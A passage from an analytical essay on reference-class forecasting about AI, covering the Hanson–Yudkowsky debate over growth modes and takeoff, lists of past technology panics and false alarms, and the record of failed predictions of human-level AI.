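In the standard form, taw's target case is the belief that the Singularity is coming, the class is beliefs in the coming of a new world, and the outcome is that the belief turned out to be false. Because the members are beliefs, the Industrial Revolution counts against taw's argument only if somebody predicted it. If nobody did, the success rate of these beliefs could still be zero, even though the Industrial Revolution brought a new world. That rate would be evidence that people are bad at predicting new worlds, not that new worlds never arrive.

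Whether the class passes the spread test depends on its members. Yudkowsky's example was the apocalypse of Daniel. A forecast that starts from growth statistics, or from an account of how machines might design better machines, is an outlier among religious prophecies. Adding political utopias and old predictions about technology to the class would bring the forecast within range, but a success rate of exactly zero would then be hard to believe without a count.

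As for the cause test, such beliefs most likely fail because people long for or dread a transformed world and accept weak evidence for it. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion probably do the same. That is a reason to discount their confidence, but it doesn't affect whether a machine can design a better machine.

*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing list discussion from five years earlier, includes a version of this class that someone could count. One participant suggested collecting predictions of events that the predictor had called unprecedented, then finding out how many came true and how long they took. Another objected that if a reference class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call it an outside view. That seems too strict, because someone could compile this list without knowing the outcomes, an advantage that most of the classes in the 2010 dispute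 lack.

### How Hanson got a doubling time of weeks

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He treated history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which output doubled at regular intervals, with a few transitions to much faster modes. He fitted two models, which people in the dispute later confused with each other.

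The first model adds four exponential curves. Hanson listed the growth of animal brains first for comparison, since the largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years. Each speed-up in the last column is a doubling time divided by the next one.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 times |
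| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | 15 times |
| Industry, from 1903 | 15 years | 4 times |

Hanson assumed that the next mode's speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing 15 years by each earlier speed-up gives his four answers of about 0.1, 0.05, 1 and 4 years. Leaving out the unnamed mode and going straight from farming to industry gives a speed-up of 57 times and an answer of 14 weeks. So the first model gives answers from three weeks to four years, depending on which transition the next one resembles.

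Hanson suspected that the 58-year mode was not a real period in history. It seemed to be there because a simple sum cannot describe a slow change from farming to industry. His second model, which he preferred, combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where a sets how sharp the transition is. With a = 1 this is the simple sum. A very large a means that the economy switches at once to whichever mode is bigger, and an a close to zero means a very slow change. The best fit had a sharp transition to farming (a = 2.4) and a slow one to industry (a = 0.094). This model needs no unnamed mode. Its doubling times are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry, so the speed-ups are about 152, 246 and 144 times. Applied to 6.3 years, they gave Hanson doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

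Yudkowsky's summary lists the doubling times from the first model, then reports Hanson's forecast as one to two weeks, which comes from the second model. A reader can't derive that forecast from the listed times, because starting from a doubling time of 15 years never gives less than about three weeks.

The forecast in Hanson's own popular account is no easier to reproduce. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he wrote that growth had sped up between 60 and 250 times at each transition and that output, now doubling about every 15 years, would soon double in "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those speedups gives 3 to 13 weeks. Dividing 6.3 years instead gives roughly 1 to 5.5 weeks, so he may have had the second model in mind.

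Hanson's estimate had also changed over the years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to a mailing list that June, gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of a later version of the paper mentions a doubling time "measured in days". Most of the change comes from the choice of model, and the set of past transitions stayed nearly the same.

### Testing the growth modes

Hanson called the agreement among his three speed-ups a remarkably precise estimate. That agreement depends on the doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy has never grown that fast. Hanson explained the gap between 6.3 and 15 years by saying that the world was still in the middle of its slow transition, and that industry's contribution would overtake farming's in 2020. At that point, the growth rate in his formula is the average of the two modes' rates, or between 5 and 6 per cent a year.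 World output has been growing at roughly 3 per cent, so the model that produced the shortest doubling times got this prediction wrong.

Hanson ran a holdout test using only the data up to 1900. The first model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The second predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the transition to industry at 2060. Hanson concluded that the models were better at predicting growth rates than dates. But the Industrial Revolution was already under way in the data he kept, so this tests how well the curves extend, not whether one transition resembles another. To test the resemblance, someone in 1700 who knew only about brains, hunting and farming could have multiplied farming's growth rate by 148 or 267, which would have predicted a doubling time of three to six years for the next mode. The actual doubling time was 15 years,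 about three to five times as long. That is not bad for such a distant guess, but the same error would turn a forecast of two weeks into one of two months.

The class does worse on the selection test. Its members are transitions to faster growth, so all of them sped up growth by definition. In Spectrum, Hanson named fire, writing, computers and plastics as great innovations that did not change the basic growth rate. A list of great innovations made without knowing their effects would have included all of these, so its base rate of speed-ups would have been low. Hanson's class can therefore help estimate how much faster growth would become if AI caused a new transition, but not whether AI will cause one, which is mostly how he presented it.

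The class passes the spread test only because its members are so different. Hanson acknowledged that brain volume over half a billion years and economic output over two centuries are not the same quantity. An AI economy is surely more like an industrial economy than an industrial economy is like the evolution of animal brains.

Hanson did offer causes. One idea in the 1998 paper is that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Ten years later he argued that AI could transform the whole economy, which no improvement to one small sector could do, because human time is scarce everywhere and wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most human work would be much quicker to produce than people, and their cost would fall as fast as the cost of computing. As the economy grew faster, it would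 also spend more on improving computers.

Without its reference class of past transitions, this argument loses little except the doubling time of one or two weeks. The causes it cites still give a reason to expect faster growth. A reader of *Testing My Growth Model* quoted a separate model of Hanson's, built from economic theory, in which machine intelligence makes output grow by 45 per cent a year and double every 18 months. That is about forty times as long as two weeks.

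Some economists and forecasters also doubt that the modes exist. Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, in which Open Philanthropy credited Hanson as the first to study output over such a stretch, treats growth as a continuous acceleration. *A note on historical economic growth* compares the two readings. If growth has accelerated continuously, there were no separate transitions and so there is no class of them. Hanson had tried a curve of that kind. It fitted worse than his four exponentials, with an average error of 10 per cent against 1.8, and it reached infinity in 2004. (A famous paper of 1960 had fitted a similar curve to world population, with doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026.)

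The data probably can't settle this. One participant in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a growth model himself, pointed out that any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if one never says how large or regular the errors may be. He thought the data were so poor that sophisticated mathematics might give no more insight than talking it through.

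### The origin of life and of human design

Yudkowsky's reference class rests on a theory about search. In *The First World Takeover* (2008), he wrote that improvements did not accumulate before there was life. A star that burned longer did not make the next star burn longer. Then a molecule began to copy itself with occasional errors. Some errors produced molecules that copied themselves better, and those molecules became the starting point for further errors. He thought nobody could have foreseen this by extending earlier trends, because nothing like it had happened before.

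The arrival of human designers was the next such change. Yudkowsky illustrated its size in a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent takes about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. He thought an AI that redesigned itself would change the process of design again.

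This class does best on the cause test. A new way of searching plausibly caused the enormous changes that followed, and an AI that can improve its own design would also have a new way of searching. But we can't tell from two past cases how much it would gain from each round of improvement.

Yudkowsky's class fails the selection test in the same way as Hanson's. He called its members "huge" changes in the nature of optimization, so the size of the outcome is part of the definition. Finding a base rate would require listing every change in how evolution or people search for better designs, including sexual reproduction, writing and the printing press, and then checking which had effects on that scale. The spread test is of little use because the class has only two members, and so only one distance between them.

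The comparison also gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion to take only weeks. Yudkowsky expected a "local hard takeoff", in which one AI system rapidly outgrows everything else. The origin of life was a huge event, but it took billions of years to produce a brain. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008 that he used the origin of life only to convey how large an event he had in mind, not to extrapolate from it, so by his own account his forecast came from causal reasoning.

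### Would one AI project take over?

Unlike taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected a dramatic change, but they disagreed about who would gain from it. In his June 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that early adopters had gained a smaller advantage with each transition, and that a single AI in a basement would therefore not take over the world.

He gave three reasons for the pattern. Fewer generations now pass during each doubling of the economy, so a leader has less time to pull away. People have become better at sharing information, so an insight can spread by being copied, without its owners displacing other people. Economies also depend on each other over larger areas. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a lot relative to everyone else.

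This is a better use of the class than the estimate in weeks, because other people can check whether the causes still apply. A commenter immediately did so, writing that it is hard to keep a farming method or a factory secret, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell only access to it. If he is right, the second of Hanson's causes is weaker for AI than for farming or industry. That difference could undo part of the trend, and nobody could predict this from the four transitions, because it was absent from all of them.

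### Surface similarities

Yudkowsky's main objection was that Hanson had grouped events by how they look from outside. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he complained that using the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly settles the argument before it starts. He contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. One is to note that other people who drank it died, and the other is to know what coniine, the poison in hemlock, does where nerves meet muscles. The second method could work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

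Hanson thought this was a false choice. Much like Goodman, he argued in his reply to Yudkowsky, *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, that which features matter depends on the purpose. A hammer and a mask may be alike to someone decorating a wall but not to someone packing a toolbox, so no feature is deep or shallow in itself. He said his own categories came from research on economic growth and innovation, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades.

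The last claim is true of much of Hanson's vocabulary, but not of his reference class. He wrote in 1998 that he knew of no earlier formal model of long-term history as a series of exponential modes. Economists had tested models of growth within the industrial era and of the change from farming to industry, but they had not tested the assumption that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. His forecast in weeks depends on that assumption.

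Yudkowsky's alternative is to reason about how something works inside, which can also be difficult. In *The Outside View's Domain*, he imagined a debate with Plato, who argues that life follows death because waking follows sleep. The opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with sleep, while the opponent suggests that it may be like neither. Comparing surface features gives them no way to settle the dispute. The opponent proposes discussing what happens inside a living thing, because then they would at least be arguing about the same facts. Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers could design a spacecraft to land on the Moon before any had landed there. But those engineers understood their parts very precisely. He admitted that where people don't, reasoning about internals is hard and justifies only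 weak, vague predictions, and even those only when the evidence is very lopsided.

### Did Hanson try to end the argument?

Hanson ended his June 2008 post by warning that people tend to favour the inside view because it lets them show off what they know, and that they justify this by explaining why the current case is exceptional. He advised readers to expect such excuses about the next singularity and keep "a wary open mind".

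Yudkowsky read this as pressure to stop looking further. In his 2010 essay, he listed the evidence behind a homework prediction student by student, then listed Hanson's four growth modes, and asked how the first list could show that nobody should look beyond the second. He thought taw and Hanson were using the authority of the homework experiments to support a case the experiments did not cover.

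Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had done far more than project a trend from three jumps. He agreed that inside and outside views form a continuum, with outside views using features that are easy to see and widely known to be useful, and inside views using less familiar features and longer chains of inference. He thought the tendency of longer chains to be unreliable was a reason for care, and that pointing it out was not an attempt to end the conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end it, but maintained that he had in this post.

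Their long debate supports Hanson on the general charge. But the warning in his post makes his reference class harder to test. Someone applying the cause test has to look for ways in which AI differs from farming and industry, and Hanson had told his readers in advance to treat such differences as excuses. The commenter's point about secret code raises the kind of difference that should be considered.

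### Claiming the right class afterwards

Yudkowsky complained that no one ever loses at reference class tennis. If one AI system takes over, people will say that it was like the origin of life and unlike agriculture. If the whole economy accelerates, they will say the opposite. If nothing happens, they will say that the excitement was like the apocalypse of Daniel. In each case, people will judge from the outcome which similarities mattered, and the class that fits will look as if it had been the natural one all along.

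Each side can fix this by writing down, before the event, what would count against its reference class, including a date. A commenter on Hanson's model noted that if growth took off in 2130, Hanson would be right about "within a century or so", but most of the people who had heard him would be dead. Hanson's method allows a wide range of dates. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the second model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, and both years passed without one. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the date is 2072, and counting the doublings differently gives dates between 2067 and 2120.

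A public statistic that anyone could check afterwards would help as well. AI Impacts describes a definition of "slow takeoff" from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. This would not separate Hanson's view from Yudkowsky's very well, though. In the gentler of two scenarios in Hanson's Spectrum article, output starts to double annually within three years of growth becoming unusual, which leaves barely enough time for a four-year doubling first. They would need another measure for how widely the gains are shared.

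The forecasts below show what such a commitment might look like. The thresholds are invented, and none of the three writers agreed to them.

| Class | Forecast before 2100 | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a new world (taw) | World output never doubles within four years | It does |
| Growth modes (Hanson) | Output doubles within a year, and many countries share the gains | No such doubling, or one project takes most of the gains |
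| Origin of life and human design (Yudkowsky) | One AI project outgrows the rest of the world economy | No project does |

A single correct forecast would not prove that taw, Hanson or Yudkowsky had chosen the right class, because someone can be right for the wrong reason. But committing to a forecast in advance would stop each of them from changing it once they knew the answer.

### Evidence from the speed of AI research

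Well before 2100, people can measure whether AI is speeding up AI design. These measurements are evidence about the causes that Hanson and Yudkowsky proposed, but we can't use them to determine which past events AI belongs with.

Both men assumed that machines could take over skilled mental work, so evidence that AI does a growing share of research supports both of them. Evidence for an intelligence explosion would also have to show that each improvement brings the next one sooner. A tool that doubled researchers' speed once, with no further gains, would be valuable but wouldn't meet this condition.

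The futurist Ray Kurzweil's graph of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, continued smoothly past the point where computers exceeded the human brain. Yudkowsky argued to him that the pace of Moore's law depends on human engineers, so faster engineers should make chips improve faster. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the problems might get harder as quickly as the machines got better at solving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match, but they might, at least for a time. Testing this would require measuring how quickly results improve, not just what share of the research AI does.

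Such returns have varied in earlier cases. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky noted that exponential growth in computing power only steadily increases how far ahead a chess program can search. Better algorithms, however, let a later program on slower hardware reach a rating about 500 points above that of IBM's Deep Blue. The number of scientific papers grows much faster than the benefits of science seem to. He thought it a mistake to predict AI's returns from the most common type of curve among such cases, as though AI's curve were drawn at random from them. Each case shows what happened when people added a particular resource, such as hardware or researchers, to a particular problem.

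Hanson's theory suggests that a new growth mode should begin as a small part of the old economy that is already growing at the new, faster rate. He found a possible precedent in scientific journals, whose number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. A fast-growing AI industry would fit this pattern, but so would many industries that never changed the world's growth rate. Hanson noted that such sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits their growth.

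Some recent forecasts don't use the past transitions. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories on its own, and finally builds with molecular-scale machinery. The amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. That is close to Hanson's shortest figures, although his are for output. The agreement is not confirmation, because Forethought's figure depends on how fast machines could build more machines, which engineers can dispute without deciding whether AI is more like farming or the first living cell.

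## Forecasts that rest on earlier failed warnings and promises

When taw grouped the Singularity with earlier beliefs in a new world, the class consisted of past beliefs rather than past events. Two other common forecasts about AI rest on classes of this kind. Some people say that the fear of AI will pass, because people once feared writing, bicycles and radio and got over it. Others say that the dates experts now give for human-level AI will turn out wrong, because people have long said it is twenty years away.

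Someone can make either forecast without knowing how an AI system works. This fits the argument in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how to interpret the history of technology.

### Nine fears that people got over

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* is a clear example of the argument from old fears. It starts from Techlashed, an interactive timeline of technology panics that Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built largely with AI, and then goes through nine cases.

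| Technology | What people feared |
|---|---|
| Writing | Weaker memories and only the appearance of wisdom |
| Printing press | Too much information, corrupted morals |
| Bicycle | A disfigured "bicycle face" and damage to the body |
| Telegraph | The end of leisure |
| Kodak camera | Loss of privacy |
| Radio | Children addicted to crime dramas |
| Television | The break-up of the family |
| Video games | Violent young people |
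| Internet and social media | All of these at once |

In the standard form, X is the fear of AI, K is fears of new technologies and O is "came to nothing". Dossier grants that this time could be different but calls the record close to one-sided, which implies a base rate near 100 per cent. It gives no rule for choosing cases. Judging by its nine examples, it includes technologies that once caused alarm and that people now use without worry.

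The first problem is with O. People feared that the Kodak camera would destroy privacy, and Dossier answers that photography did not end civilisation, which is a much easier test to pass. It also counts the Reformation among the good results of printing, but a sixteenth-century bishop who worried about what cheap books would do to his flock would have thought the Reformation proved him right. One reader replied that television, video games and the internet are still destroying families. The reader may be wrong, but Dossier's evidence doesn't settle it, because it shows that people got used to these things, not that the fears were groundless.

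People can also get used to something harmful. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), many experts warned about the effects on health when American companies proposed adding lead to petrol in 1925. Leaded petrol still spread around the world, and countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s. At its peak in the middle of that decade, it put about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year in the US and Europe. In 1960, a list of feared inventions that had become ordinary could have included both leaded petrol and the radio.

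### The warnings that are missing

A list of panics fails the selection test because people seldom call an alarm a panic once it has proved justified. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and a similar one about CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, to 1974. Neither warning is on Dossier's list of nine.

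Suppose that over a century people gave 20 serious warnings about new technologies, and 8 of them came true, a base rate of 40 per cent. A writer who collects "panics" will find only the 12 that failed, so the rate in that collection will be zero. Looking harder doesn't help, because if there were 200 warnings and 80 came true, a diligent collector would find 120 failures and be even more confident that such warnings fail.

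Someone could also make the opposite mistake with the same history. All 14 case studies in the 2001 volume concerned warnings that people had ignored and that turned out to be right, so anyone who used them as the reference class would conclude that warnings always come true.

Other collections of panics have similar limits. Cashmore's *Mediaphobia* introduces its timeline of fears about new media, such as the telephone, by saying that we eventually accept the media that once horrified us. Eight of Dossier's nine cases are also media, and the other is the bicycle. Media can plausibly harm minds, morals and family life, and such harms are slow and hard to measure. On the spread test, the worry that AI will flood culture with low-quality text and pictures falls well within the range of these cases, but the nine include no close counterpart to the worries that AI will take people's jobs or run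 rivers dry, which Dossier also predicts will pass.

Dossier does reply to those worries separately. It points out, for instance, that computing has become vastly more efficient and that companies with large energy bills have a strong incentive to continue the trend. That argument may be good or bad, but its strength doesn't depend on whether people once feared bicycles.

A better class would start from a definition that leaves the outcome open. *Technopanics* (Thierer, 2013) describes these panics as intense public, political and academic responses to a technology. An observer can judge intensity at the time, so in principle one could list every intense response since 1900 and then find out which were justified, though even this might be difficult. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) finds that worries about new technologies keep returning and that the research they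 prompt is often inefficient and ineffective. If so, some fears will have faded before anyone found out whether they were justified, and a fair count would have to record them as unknown.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The closest thing to such a count is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 volume on early warnings. They examined how often governments had regulated a suspected hazard that later proved harmless. They searched for phrases such as "health scares", "over-regulation" and "false alarms", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, think tanks and other organisations. They found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction, then compared each with the current science, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

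They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. A regulator had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk was not there. Four cases qualified:

- the extra corn that US officials had farmers plant in 1971 against a blight that did not return;
- the American campaign of 1976 to vaccinate everyone against swine flu;
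- the warning label that the US required on saccharin from 1977;
- the reluctance of US regulators to allow food irradiation.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. The science was still unsettled for another third. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, disputes in which people had considered only one of several risks, or cases in which removing one danger would have created another.

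The 88 cases are also a selected group. Each was included because somebody had already called it a false alarm, and most came from just four works. A search for health scares that came to nothing would not turn up asbestos. "4 of 88" therefore can't be used as the base rate of false alarms or to estimate what share of all warnings prove right. Hansen and Tickner go further than their evidence when they conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, since they had no count of ignored warnings selected in a comparable way.

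Hansen and Tickner's definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link. Because no government withdrew the vaccine, Hansen and Tickner class the scare as an unregulated alarm, not a false one. The Scientific Alliance objected, in a comment on the Cambridge Network website, that under this rule no campaigner's claim can count as false until a regulator has acted on it. The rule suits Hansen and Tickner's study, which was about over-regulation. Measuring how often alarms prove right requires a different rule, one that counts the vaccine scare as a failure, along with the old fear that coffee causes pancreatic cancer.

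"Real risk" is also a broad category. Two of the works that supplied cases had dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 US government assessment found that most forests were not known to have suffered, but that some sensitive ones had, especially high-elevation spruce and fir forests in the east. That is enough to count acid rain as a real risk, even though a prediction that forests would die generally would have been wrong.

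The review measures how reliable lists of false alarms are. Hansen and Tickner found that writers collecting overreactions had included nearly thirty hazards that, in their reading, were real. That is a good reason to look into each of Dossier's nine cases separately before accepting it as a false alarm.

The officials behind the swine flu campaign were themselves reasoning from a reference class. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Large epidemics had struck the US in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in about 1977, and as far as officials knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population of some 200 million. About 40 million people had the injection, the campaign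 caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came. The officials may well have been relying on a selective record, because a new strain that infected a few dozen people and died out could easily have escaped notice.

### Does it matter who is afraid?

The argument from old fears can be made stronger. Armstrong defended reference classes of speakers on the grounds that human bias may be the same in every era. If people are nervous about whatever is new, their nervousness about AI is weak evidence about AI. That tendency is a real cause shared by old and current fears, and it justifies ignoring a fear that comes only from novelty.

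It is less clear that this reference class covers the warnings now in dispute. Fisher and Severini describe the statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, who had left Google that month. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the alarm was loudest among the developers who had designed the technology. In contrast, the people on Dossier's list who worried about radio were moralists. The subdivision test would separate past warnings by specialists from those by everyone else and compare how often each group was right. Experts were right to warn about leaded petrol but wrong about swine flu, and a handful of examples can't show which is more typical.

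Specialists' moods and interests may also affect their forecasts. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen calls some people who warn about AI naive and others self-interested, arguing that heavy regulation would protect established companies from new competitors. Even if both men are right, that only justifies giving the warnings less weight, and a reader would still have to ask what AI systems can do.

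### Is AI always twenty years away?

The joke that AI is always twenty years away has a scholarly source, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper used a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had assembled the database by searching the literature. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave some indication of when machines would match human thinking.

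Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the middle of the range if the predictor gave one, and the year with a 50 per cent chance if the predictor gave that. He also labelled each prediction as coming from an expert or a non-expert.

Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) placed AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed by the time of the study were spread over time in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing. They also tested the joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little evidence for it. Among the 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their own expected death.

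So the pattern exists, but "always" greatly exaggerates it, since two thirds of the experts chose some other horizon. Alan Turing, writing in 1950, made a prediction for the year 2000. Fisher and Severini describe a more extreme case, the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the growth of coal extraction to predict that progress would rise towards infinity by 2025. Part of the cluster at twenty years might come from how the predictions were coded. Armstrong had to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or a final date. If it means a range, "within forty years" counts as a prediction of twenty years.

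Later surveys don't show a fixed distance either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, and Sarma and colleagues say the review isn't systematic, so it is more useful as a guide to the debate than as a measurement.) The review cites a large 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 24 years away, inside the old range. But the same survey a year earlier gave 2060, which was 38 years away.

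The expected date for AI moved 13 years earlier in a single year. If AI were always twenty years off, the date would have moved one year later. On Metaculus, some estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable work as well as people can, went from fifty years away to five years away as of 2025. But Kokotajlo moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, which looks like a small example of the older pattern of pushing the date back.

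Sarma and colleagues think that a shift across several methods strengthens the signal, but caution that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they might make the same mistakes. The shift refutes the claim that the forecast date always stays the same number of years away, but it can't show that the new dates are better than the old ones.

### Why every date that has passed was too early

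A more basic problem with using the failed dates as a reference class is that, until the event happens, every date that has passed is wrong, even if the guesses are accurate as a group. Suppose that in 1950 ten people each guess when some event will happen. Their guesses are 1960, 1970 and so on, every ten years up to 2050, and the event happens in 2000. A critic who checks the record in 1995 finds that all four dates that have passed were wrong. Yet the median guess is 2005, only five years late, and the group's next date is exactly right.

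The critic was bound to find only failed predictions. As long as an event has not happened, every predicted date that has passed was too early, and predictions that named the right year or a later one can't be judged yet. The class therefore fails the selection test, even if the historian who compiled it was careful and left nothing out.

The holdout test gives a misleadingly good result for the same reason. Someone who argued in 1980 that the next predicted dates for human-level AI would fail, because all the earlier ones had, would have been right about the dates in the 1980s, the 1990s and beyond. But this rule keeps working until human-level AI arrives and then fails once, when a correct forecast matters most. Until then, its record would be the same whether human-level AI was five years away or five hundred.

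A fairer test would use questions where forecasts can turn out either too early or too late, such as questions about next year's AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, puts such questions to a panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reported that recent results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Anyone who had concluded from the old failures that people in this field expect too much too soon, and adjusted these forecasts to correct for it, would have made them less accurate.

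This does not make an early date for AGI correct. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. They also describe how benchmarks can mislead. Scores on a widely used test of expert knowledge rose from about 43 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2023. But one study found that the model with the higher score could guess missing answer options 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in advance. So experts can underestimate scores without underestimating what the systems can do. Still, the panel's record is evidence against a rule that AI always disappoints.

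### Why the early forecasters failed, and what has changed

The cause test asks whether whatever led the old forecasters astray is still at work. Armstrong and Sotala give three main explanations.

One problem with forecasts of human-level AI is the lack of feedback. Research on expertise shows that people judge well when they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive does so once or twice, about a machine that has never existed, and may die before the answer is known. That has not changed, and Sarma and colleagues still list the lack of a track record as a basic weakness of the field. But forecasters can now break the question into smaller ones and check their predictions on those, as Armstrong and Sotala advised.

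Many predictors also treated AI as a matter of hard work alone. They estimated how fast the brain computes, projected the growth of computing power, and forecast AI for the year machines would match the brain. Armstrong and Sotala call this predicting "grind", and they think people are fairly good at it. Nobody can predict an insight in the same way. Mathematicians, for example, seldom say when someone will solve a famous problem, because they don't know what idea is missing. A date based on computing power is therefore useful only if the predictor can show that no new idea is needed, which many never tried to do.

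Forecasters now have more evidence on this point, because researchers have found that language models improve in a regular way with more computing power and data. One of the main disagreements that Sarma and colleagues describe is whether this will be enough to reach AGI. Some researchers expect present methods to suffice with small improvements, while others think these methods will run into limits that only a new approach can overcome. If the second group is right, today's forecasters are repeating the old mistake with better data. The earlier failures don't settle which group is right, but they are a reason to ask anyone who offers a date whether it assumes that present methods will be enough.

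The third explanation is that researchers have an incentive to predict a machine twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong before they retire. This explanation applies less well to people who now say 2030, since they will have to face their colleagues in a few years. They may have other incentives, such as attracting investment, but those would need a separate argument, and there is no sixty-year record of forecasts made under them.

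### What a bad record is evidence of

People who cite old failures have a strong case if they limit its scope. Armstrong and Sotala's collection gives solid grounds for discounting dates for AI, much as broken promises do for a vendor's claims. How far to discount them, and where that leaves the forecast, follows from a standard rule of probability:

odds after hearing the experts = odds before × P(they say it | AI is coming) / P(they say it | AI is not coming)

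Suppose you put the chance of human-level AI within twenty years at 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7. You then learn that experts expect it within that time. If they would say so 60 per cent of the time whether or not it was coming, their forecast is no evidence either way and your estimate stays at 30 per cent. If they know a little, and would say so 80 per cent of the time when it was coming and 60 per cent when it was not, you multiply your odds by 80/60. That makes them 4 to 7, or about 36 per cent.

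The experts' forecast should lower your probability below 30 per cent only if experts are more likely to promise AI when it is not coming than when it is. The record can't show this, because it covers past decades when AI was not about to arrive. Nobody has yet observed what experts say in the last twenty years before AI arrives, unless those years have already begun.

The same arithmetic applies to warnings. If newspapers run alarming stories about every invention, an alarming story about AI should neither raise nor lower a reader's estimate of the danger.

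A defender can reply that the failed forecasts are also evidence about AI itself, because seventy years of effort without success suggest that the problem is hard. That is a fair point, but the evidence for it comes from the unsuccessful attempts to build such a machine, and it would be just as strong if nobody had ever predicted a date.

Armstrong and Sotala recommended much greater uncertainty about any date for AI, which means taking both earlier and later dates more seriously. They did not themselves conclude that AI would come later than people expect. The advice applies to sceptics as well. Claims that something will never happen also have a poor reputation, and they quote a Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than one that carried ten people. People remember that remark because it was badly wrong, so a collection of such remarks would be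 no better as a reference class than a list of panics.

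## Forecasts that AI will spread like electricity or the internet

Some forecasters use earlier technologies to predict how fast AI will change the economy. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, expects AI to follow much the same patterns as electrification, the automobile and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, because people use them in almost every industry. In the standard form, X is AI, K is general-purpose technologies, and O is "took decades to transform the economy".

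The best-known case for this forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the word to reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, acting on its own and perhaps far more intelligent than people.

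### From a new model to reorganised work

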